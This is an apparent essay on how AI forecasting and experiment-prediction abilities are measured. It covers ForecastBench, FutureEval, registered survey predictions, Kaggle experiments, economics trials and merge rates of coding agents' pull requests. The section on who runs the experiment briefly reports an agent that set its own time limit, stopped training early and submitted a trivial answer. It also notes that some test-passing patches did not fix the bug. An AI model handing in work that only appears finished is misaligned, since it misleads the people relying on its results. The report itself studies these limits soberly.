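Cassi's lead is therefore 0.0047, much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' margin runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354. The comparison also assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. That may be false, since AI systems now trade on prediction markets and may have made prices more accurate. If so, today's superforecasters might struggle to repeat their old margin, and Cassi's margin would be more impressive than it looks. But de Neufville notes that top human forecasters now use AI for research, so they may have improved too.

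The new superforecaster round planned for autumn 2026 would settle much of this, but the institute does not appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment expects that another single round would also soon go out of date.

FutureEval avoids the problem because Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its recent results are therefore better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's. The 2026 seasons no longer support the argument Good Judgment made in its July post, which cited Metaculus' finding that Pros had won every quarterly comparison by a large margin.

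Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its own forecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. It cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, in which teams consistently did better than individuals. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' post made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Both points are fair, because the median gives the human side the benefit of averaging but not of discussion.

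In FutureEval, the Pros have both, and the bots still came close to them. But FutureEval scores the Pros and the bots at one moment, so it does not test how well either group revises a forecast over weeks.

### Copying market prices

A system could also do well by copying human forecasts. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5 largely repeated the market prices in its prompts, and says nobody has checked whether the leading systems do the same.

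Dominus later showed that copying market prices alone cannot explain Cassi's result. In August 2026, Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, compared with 70.9 for resubmitting the prices in the prompts. Copying the more recent prices from the day forecasts were due would have scored 72.3. Cassi's system may still start from the price and adjust it. The superforecasters could do that too, because they received the same kind of prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts.

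Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and would have done better to copy it. Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 when tested separately, but neither result is significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because the institute and Good Judgment had already singled them out. This argument is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for being near the top of the same leaderboard. A respondent to the February survey had warned that, with enough evaluations, some system would eventually beat the human baseline by luck.

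An AI system can agree closely with the market without copying it. One anonymous system in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. But about half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close to the market.

In FutureEval, bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. They can still look for a prediction market on the same event, but so can Pros.

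If a system relies on market prices, it may miss cases in which good human forecasters know better. Good Judgment describes a backtest by the Financial Times on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations cited market trackers as a main source. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Federal Reserve cut rates, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90%. This is weak evidence, because the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and forecasts of 100% score better than more cautious ones until one turns out to be wrong.

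Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters' forecasts for 16 races, taken the day before the election, had an average Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket's prices. These scores are based on a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. A Republican win there would make them 0.108 and 0.130. The 0.015 gap between the first pair of scores is close to the superforecasters' margin over the market on ForecastBench in 2024. But the races were not independent. Superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket in the Democratic candidates in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, all of whom won, so a single correct judgement about the national mood could account for much of the difference.

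### Whether the questions resemble real decisions

Good Judgment's clients often ask about unfamiliar geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there is little data. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench contains few such questions, even among the market questions meant to test judgement. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer both largely from sports or climate statistics. Many respondents to the February survey likewise expected AI to do well on weather, sport and finance but to struggle with geopolitics.

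FutureEval covers a wider range of topics, including elections, law, health and space. Its spring results may follow the same pattern. The bots led by 3.47 points on 21 numeric questions, but trailed by 2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small samples. In a separate Metaculus tournament on finance, Preseen's bot beat every human entrant.

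De Neufville used to think AI's weaker judgement would hold it back, and wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks judgement matters less than he believed, because people often rely on it when proper research would take too long. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic PDFs. A question that seems to have little data may therefore have more than a human forecaster could find in time.

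People making decisions may need more than an accurate probability. De Neufville points out that they also need to know why an event is likely, what would change its chances and how the alternatives compare. Good Judgment adds that someone first has to work out the right question. Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval scores any of this.

Still, a tie in accuracy would be useful because AI is much cheaper. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch for the chance that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, whereas he estimates that a team of superforecasters would take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance, Preseen's gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. These forecasts are close to each other, but their accuracy can't be checked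 until 2040. Most long-range forecasts also can't be checked for years, so the benchmark results are little evidence of how accurate AI is at making them.

An AI system that matches the best human forecasters may still forecast some subjects badly, because the humans do too. Alexander says that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so this miss alone proves little, but Alexander describes a series of errors in the same direction.

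### Conditional and causal questions

Decision-makers comparing options often need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession next year if the opposition wins the election. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers he interviewed believed that AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters. They expected to have better measurements within a few months.

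Conditional forecasts are also harder to grade. If the opposition loses an election, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had won, so evaluators can score only the forecasts whose condition came true.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a choice would cause. Suppose the economy has an even chance of being weak on election day, and the winner has no effect on it.

| Economy on election day | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a recession next year, whoever wins |
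|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 40% | 10% |

The chance that the opposition wins is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The chance that it wins and a recession follows is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.26. The correct forecast for a recession if the opposition wins is therefore 0.26 ÷ 0.6, or about 43%. The same calculation for a government victory gives about 23%. A weak economy causes both the recession and the opposition's victory, but a voter who compared the two forecasts might conclude that the opposition causes recessions.

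A forecaster can correct for this by making separate forecasts for weak and strong economies. In this example, the winner makes no difference in either kind of economy. Real elections involve many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. Few people would make that many forecasts, but an AI system could. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he doesn't know of any study that tests how well it works.

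Causal forecasts are difficult to test because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play it forward many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can compare an AI system's causal forecasts with the measured effect. A game is much simpler than a real economy, so accuracy in Freeciv may not carry over. Alexander hopes the gap between a system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in both.

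## Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can measure a treatment's effect by running an experiment that randomly assigns who receives it, then comparing those who did with those who didn't. Any difference beyond what chance would produce is the treatment's effect. With such experiments, evaluators can grade causal predictions about the real world as well as about games like Freeciv. Accurate predictions would also be useful in themselves, because asking a model costs far less than running most experiments.

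A correct prediction is weak evidence of predictive ability if the system already had access to the result. Evaluators can rule this out more or less firmly depending on when the system makes its prediction.

| When the system predicts | Who knows the result | What evaluators have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone runs the experiment | Nobody | The dated record of the prediction |
| After the experiment but before publication | The researchers | That the researchers kept the result private |
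| After publication, using a model with an earlier training cutoff | Anyone who reads the paper | That the cutoff is accurate and the result did not come out earlier |

### CASP and blind prediction

Biologists ran blind tests of this kind long before language models existed. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well computer programs predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. CASP's organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just worked out, or expect to work out soon, but have not made public. Contestants receive only the amino acid sequence and must submit a predicted shape by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratories'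 results.

CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors line up the predicted and real shapes and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% would give a score of 70. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4, far ahead of every other contestant. Memorised answers could not explain this result, because the real shapes were not yet public.

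Protein shapes are also unusually good for grading predictions. They are precise, and a laboratory has little reason to hide a shape because it is disappointing. Researchers have more reason to hide disappointing results when they test whether something works, because they usually hope for a particular answer.

### Predictions registered before a survey

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, recorded their predictions before anyone had collected the answers, which CASP does not usually do. They used the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of adults in Baltimore City and Baltimore County. On 8 July 2026, they publicly registered predictions for 22 questions that were new that year, along with the tests and pass marks they would use to grade the predictions. The survey then went out, and 1,161 residents answered it.

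The predictions came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The researchers simulated each of the 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025 by giving the model that person's demographic details and answers to 258 earlier questions, then asking it to answer the new questions as that person.

Bafna and colleagues wanted to help researchers decide which questions to include in a survey, so they graded the model's ranking of the questions. For example, they checked whether city and county residents differed most on the questions where the model expected the largest differences. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

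| What the questions were ranked by | Model's correlation with the survey | Correlation between two halves of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
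| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model passed four of the six tests, failing on variance and on political differences. For the average answer, its correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two simple statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers. The 0.71 is imprecise because there were only 22 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.90. A model can rank answers well and still make large errors on single questions. This one predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, but only 37.5% had.

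The last column of the table shows how much noise there is in the answer key. Bafna and colleagues repeatedly split the 2026 respondents into two random halves and compared the rankings from each half. The rankings of average answers matched almost perfectly, so the model's shortfall there is its own error. The halves agreed poorly on political differences because conservatives and liberals gave similar answers to questions about windows, local businesses and travel, so even an excellent forecaster would have struggled to predict that ranking.

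Bafna and colleagues treat the agreement between halves as an upper limit on a model's score. That limit is somewhat too low, because both halves are noisy, whereas a perfect prediction would contain no noise. For employment, the two halves correlated at 0.55. By the usual formula for measurement error, a perfect prediction would therefore correlate at about √0.55, or 0.74, with either half. The model's correlation with a half was 0.51, so it still had room to improve.

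This is strong evidence that a model can predict human answers it has never seen. But a survey has no treatment, so the study did not test causal predictions.

### Machine-learning experiments with private results

Many AI research experiments take minutes and need no human participants, so evaluators can produce new results in bulk. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, using eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive program. The tasks included identifying dog breeds from photographs and predicting New York taxi fares.

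The researchers started each task with a middling program. They asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Kimi K3 to propose changes to it, half meant to raise its score and half to lower it. The same model then made each change and trained the new version. Of the 288 ideas, 269 were usable. Five models then saw the original program, its score, the idea and the exact change to the code, and predicted the new score.

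Bansal and colleagues appear to have run the experiments before they asked for predictions, so their evaluation was not live. But the results were new and private, which made it practically impossible for a model to have learned them in training. The models may still have benefited from old public discussions of what works in these competitions.

To compare tasks, the researchers divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. They plotted each model's predictions against the outcomes and fitted a straight line. The slope is how much the prediction grows when the actual change grows by 1σ. R² measures how closely the predictions follow the line, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect fit.

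An idea from a task on classifying leaves shows how slope and scatter each contribute to a prediction's error. Asked for a change that would make the program worse, Fable 5.1 proposed label smoothing, which trains a program to be slightly less certain of every answer. The score fell by 1.16σ, but Claude Opus 5.5 had predicted a fall of only 0.31σ. The line relating its predictions to the actual results had a slope of 0.61 and passed close to zero, so its typical prediction for a fall this large was 0.61 × 1.16σ, or about 0.71σ. The slope accounts for the gap between 1.16σ and 0.71σ. The remaining gap, between 0.71σ and 0.31σ, is scatter around the line, which lowers R².

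| Predicting model | R² | Slope | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. This is true of changes that turned out to be large, but it does not mean that users should scale the predictions up. The researchers fitted predictions to outcomes, which tends to give a slope below 1 for any cautious forecaster who cannot foresee everything. Fitting outcomes to predictions gives a slope of R² divided by the original slope, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.80. Each 1σ increase in its predictions therefore went with an increase of only about 0.8σ in the results, so users should scale its predictions down a little.

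The predictions are already good enough to help choose between ideas. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, picking the idea a model ranks highest from a large set gives, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain from picking the best one. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. But accuracy varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for the task of identifying abusive comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, Astra proposed a change that was supposed to make the program worse, and Opus predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1.00σ.

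The experiments were also small, with each run limited to 15 minutes. Predicting which changes will help would be much more useful when training a large language model, which can take months, but these results don't show that the models can make such predictions at that scale.

### Unpublished social-science experiments

Social scientists often have unpublished results, which can provide a blind test without any new experiments. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects in total. Typically, researchers show some participants a message and then compare their opinions with those of participants who did not see it.

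The researchers asked GPT-4 how people with various backgrounds would answer in each group, then subtracted one group's average from the other's. For instance, if simulated support for a policy is 54% with the message and 50% without it, the predicted effect is four percentage points. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. In the 2026 version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation remained high for studies that were still unpublished and not online at GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorised results cannot explain most of its success.

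GPT-4 did much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary that its predictions were around twice as large as the real effects. A correlation does not detect this error. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. A charity could use the model to choose the best message, but it would expect twice the actual benefit. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

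Ashokkumar and colleagues ran a second test on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once on large samples. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results than they had for the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Its success on short text messages therefore did not fully carry over to a wider range of treatments.

GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model to predict experimental results well. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues compared the predictions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 human experts for a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

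Many other studies in this field do not withhold the results. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of simulated people discussing foreign-policy decisions with real groups. The simulated and real effects were in the same direction in five of six comparisons. But the real results had been public since 2022, and the main model, GPT-4o, was released in 2024. It may have learned about the experiments in training, so its success is weaker evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

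### Papers that appeared after the training cutoff

Most scientists will not share unpublished results with evaluators, so the largest tests are backtests that use recent papers, with the model's training cutoff as the as-of date.

BrainBench, a neuroscience test from a team led by researchers at University College London, was an influential early example. Language models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that the models were right 81% of the time and the experts 63%. BrainGPT, a model with extra training on neuroscience, reached 86%. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries*, writes that the volume of noisy findings scientists have to combine motivated the work.

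BrainBench made prediction easier than it is in a laboratory. Each question offered two possible results, one of which was certain to be right, so random guessing would score 50%. A scientist planning an experiment doesn't have such a list. The altered version might also read less naturally than the original for reasons unrelated to neuroscience.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 405 tasks that specialists wrote from recent papers in physics, chemistry and biology, at a cost of $336,000. Each task describes an experiment's set-up and measurements and asks for the result. About 40% are multiple choice, 32% ask for a written answer and 28% ask for a number, which must fall within a range the specialists consider acceptable. An AI judge grades the written answers, so the scores still depend partly on an AI's judgment, which grading by real outcomes can avoid.

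Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts answering questions in their own subfields scored about 20%. If each multiple-choice question has three or four options and one right answer, random guessing on those questions alone would earn 10% to 13% of the total marks. Giving the models background facts chosen by specialists raised their scores by about three percentage points on average. Asking the models to write down useful background facts before answering usually lowered their scores.

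The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on tasks they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which predictions to act on and which to test by experiment.

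The experts can't have been confident often, because if they were right on 80% of the tasks they rated most feasible and 20% of all tasks, that group can have contained at most a quarter of the tasks. The models also did better on the tasks that experts considered feasible, so human judgement could help people decide when to trust a model.

Three of the models that Sehwag and colleagues tested may have trained on some of the papers whose results they had to predict. The papers were published after 31 March 2025, which Sehwag and colleagues write is later than the models' training cutoffs. But OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, and Anthropic says that the training data run to August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and to July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

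There is little sign that this helped them. On a leaderboard from Scale Labs, part of the company behind SciPredict, GPT-5.2 scored 20.6% and Opus 4.5 scored 23.1%. Opus 4.1, whose training data end in March 2025, scored 22.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro, with a January 2025 cutoff, came first with 25.3%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A test of newer models would need newer papers. *Singularity Gate*, another science benchmark, deals with this by retiring questions once a newly added model's cutoff passes them. It estimates cutoffs by asking models about dated world events instead of relying on developers' figures.

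### Forecasts from economists' plans

Many economists publicly register a plan for an experiment before they run it, describing the treatment and what they will measure. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave these plans to language models and asked them to predict the effects. Her main sample has 1,459 questions about 36 papers that first appeared in 2026. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the probability that a visitor to a shop bought something.

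Vivalt graded each model only on papers that appeared after its stated cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff was 30 April 2026, this left 862 questions about 21 papers. Because a paper's findings can circulate in talks or abstracts before it appears, she searched for earlier disclosures and excluded the affected papers. She also asked the models whether they remembered any of the results. They reported remembering results from some of the excluded papers but from none of those she kept.

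The table shows the mean squared error on the papers from May onward. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome so that she could compare effects on, say, income and school attendance.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

Always predicting zero does fairly well because most treatments have small effects. Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero, and 39% lower than the error from predicting the average effect in the other papers. Both alternatives are crude, so the comparison does not show whether experienced economists would have beaten Astra. When Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had predicted best, the models still did better than predicting the average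 of the remaining papers, so a few leaked results cannot account for the findings.

Unlike the models in SciPredict, most of these models estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked each for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and the results with wider ranges were harder to predict. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, the figure was only 65%. Newer models may be better at this, but the two studies also differ in subject and in their questions about uncertainty. It may be easier for a model to give a range for a number than to rate whether an experiment is necessary.

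### Publication bias

Unlike election results, many experimental results never become public. Scientists are more likely to write up an experiment that worked, and journals are more likely to accept it. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from a group of US government-funded experiments.

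Lee also cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. A forecaster who always predicted a positive result would therefore score 96% on the ordinary papers and 44% on the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may exist because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, but a test built from ordinary papers clearly favors forecasters who tend to predict positive results.

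Publication bias also exaggerates effects. Suppose that many laboratories test a treatment whose true effect is 0.20, and that chance typically moves each estimate up or down by 0.15. If journals accept only statistically significant benefits, an estimate has to exceed 1.96 × 0.15, or about 0.29, to be published. About a quarter of the estimates will, and their average will be about 0.39. A model that correctly predicts 0.20 will then seem to have underestimated the effect by about half.

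Machine learning has a similar problem. Lee describes a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparing with a weak version of the standard method. If a model predicted the result of a fair comparison, its answer would often differ from the published one. Lee suspects that models that learn from such papers make overly optimistic predictions about new experiments, and suggests testing this on clinical trials with known outcomes.

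Evaluators avoid most of this bias if they decide which results to count before they know them. Bafna and colleagues had to report all 22 questions, and Bansal and colleagues graded failures alongside successes. Vivalt's use of registered plans helps too, but her forecasts can be graded only if the economists release a paper that reports the outcome.

### Failed replications and noisy results

Even an unbiased experiment can give the wrong answer by chance, and nobody may notice until someone repeats it. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 published studies. Of the original results, 97% were statistically significant, compared with only 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were on average about half as large. A repeat can fail because its participants differ from the original ones, for example, so these failures don't prove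 that the original findings were wrong. Still, a model that correctly predicted the results of the repeats would have lost points on many questions in a benchmark built from the originals.

The accepted answer to an experimental question can change after an evaluator has scored a prediction against it. A model trained on thousands of papers may predict that a surprising effect isn't real, and be marked wrong until a replication shows that it was right. Ashokkumar and colleagues considered using such disagreements to identify the published effects that most need replication.

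Evaluators can allow for sampling error without repeating an experiment. The standard error of a result measures how far chance typically moves it from the true effect. Even a perfect forecast would miss the reported result by about that much, so Vivalt subtracts the square of the standard error from each squared error. If a model's forecast is 0.10 away from the reported effect and the standard error is 0.08, the squared error is 0.0100, the part expected from chance is 0.0064, and the adjusted error is 0.0036.

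Among the questions from May onward for which Vivalt had standard errors, this adjustment reduced Astra's mean squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145. Nearly 40% of its apparent error was therefore noise in the results it predicted. The adjustment cannot correct errors caused by bad experimental design or selective reporting.

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they could not make this kind of correction. The same program might score differently if they trained it again with different random starting values, so they don't know how high an R² even a perfect predictor could reach. Opus 5.5's 0.49 may be closer to that maximum than it looks.

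### Results that depend on who runs the experiment

Two people can follow the same description and run different experiments. Bansal and colleagues tested how much this matters by having Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 carry out the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two changes in score were within 0.25σ of each other, and for 25 the scores were identical. The large differences mostly came from vague ideas, like using additional data without specifying which. Others came from failures, such as when a model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and submitted a trivial answer.

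Predictions are more meaningful when the forecaster knows exactly what the experimenter will do. When Bansal and colleagues withheld the code and showed only the description of the idea, the three strongest models' predictions got worse, although most of the changes were within the margin of error. Vivalt found that models tended to be more accurate when economists wrote longer plans, though studies with long plans may be easier to predict for other reasons.

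Experiments on people leave more room for such differences, because researchers often change their plans or report something slightly different from what they promised. Vivalt dropped 1,549 of 3,068 otherwise usable effects because the published result did not match the question closely enough. In those cases, the papers can't show how well the models predicted the planned experiments.

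## Merged code as a grade

Evaluators can also grade a language model on its work instead of its predictions. Coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands, now submit changes to software projects as pull requests. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIDev, a public dataset, held 2.7 million pull requests from these agents by October 2025.

### From pull request to merge

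A project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, keeps its official version in a main branch. To change it, a contributor edits a copy and opens a pull request, which shows every added and deleted line next to a written description. Automated checks build the program and run its tests. Reviewers can comment, ask for revisions or approve the change, and the contributor can make further edits. Someone with authority over the project then merges the change into the main branch or closes the pull request without merging it, though some pull requests stay open indefinitely.

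Qi and colleagues describe an example from the scheduling service Cal.com. An agent called Devin rewrote a function that took about six seconds to work through hundreds of date ranges, and reported that the new version took 70 milliseconds. It also added a test that would fail if the function took more than two seconds. Three minutes after Devin opened the pull request, a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the pull request and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened it, but nobody reported measuring the speed again.

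A merge looks like a better grade than a test suite because tests cover only what their writers thought to check. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, described in the first section, found tests that rejected correct fixes. A change can also pass every test and still be unreadable, break something untested or add a feature that nobody wants. A maintainer, who has to work with the code afterwards, can consider all of this. Grading by merges also uses tasks that somebody wanted done, and the grade often arrives within hours.

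### METR's simulated merge decisions

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two kinds of grade in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, from five models. The oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

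METR simulated these decisions by uploading each patch to a private copy of the project as it had stood years earlier and paying the maintainers by the hour to say whether they would accept the patch or request changes. For the main comparison, the maintainers judged only patches that had passed the benchmark's automated tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This seems reasonable, because a check of failed patches for 27 tasks found only one task where the tests had rejected a good patch.

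METR also tested how strict the maintainers were as reviewers. It gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, without saying which patches came from people. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections were close calls, since on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because every human patch passed the tests. METR reports that the average gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. The approximate rates below are derived from those two gaps.

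| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

After the adjustment, maintainers would merge a little over half of the patches that pass the tests. But the gap depends heavily on the 68% figure, which comes from 47 patches. By the usual formula, the true figure could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's stated margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty.

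Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that strict reviewing reduces acceptance of human and AI patches in the same proportion. If many AI patches were borderline, strictness would lower their acceptance rate more, and the adjusted gap would be too large. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI patches.

The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or just that maintainer has higher standards.

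Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks that better prompts would solve many of these problems. The agents had one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. The results therefore show that the test scores overstated how often the agents produced finished work, but not that the models couldn't produce mergeable code. They are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

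### Merge rates of real pull requests

Real merge decisions are far more numerous, though nobody controls which tasks the agents attempt. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents in the AIDev dataset, all to projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. The projects had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open.

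The table gives each agent's merge rate from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), calculated from the same pull requests. The last column comes from Qi and colleagues.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Whose account opens them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | The user's |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | The user's |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | The user's |
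| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | The agent's |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | The agent's |

Codex opened about two-thirds of the pull requests, so the overall rate mostly describes Codex. Without it, the rate falls from 71.5% to 51%.

Merge rates also vary by type of task. Projects merged 84% of changes to documentation but only 55% of changes meant to improve performance. Codex was well ahead of Copilot within each common type of task, so differences in task type do not explain its lead. For bug fixes, Codex's merge rate was 82%, compared with 42% for Copilot.

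A better explanation may be who decides whether to merge. When an agent works through its user's account, that user can often merge the change. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 pull requests that were meant to make software faster. Users had merged their own agents' work in 81% of the merged pull requests from Codex, 95% of those from Cursor and 84% of those from Claude Code. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, and wherever the record shows who made the decision, it was someone else. Users can also discard a bad change before opening a pull request, so it never enters the dataset.

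Submitters also merge their own human-written pull requests, but less often than agent-written ones. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the submitter merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones.

Projects also differ greatly in how often they merge agents' pull requests. In Qi and colleagues' sample, the merge rate was 33% in projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests, and 84% in projects that had merged over 90%. A project's past merge rate predicted the outcome better than anything the researchers measured about the change itself. That rate may partly reflect the quality of the work the project receives, but an agent could rise in a ranking by merge rate just by working on projects that accept more pull requests from agents.

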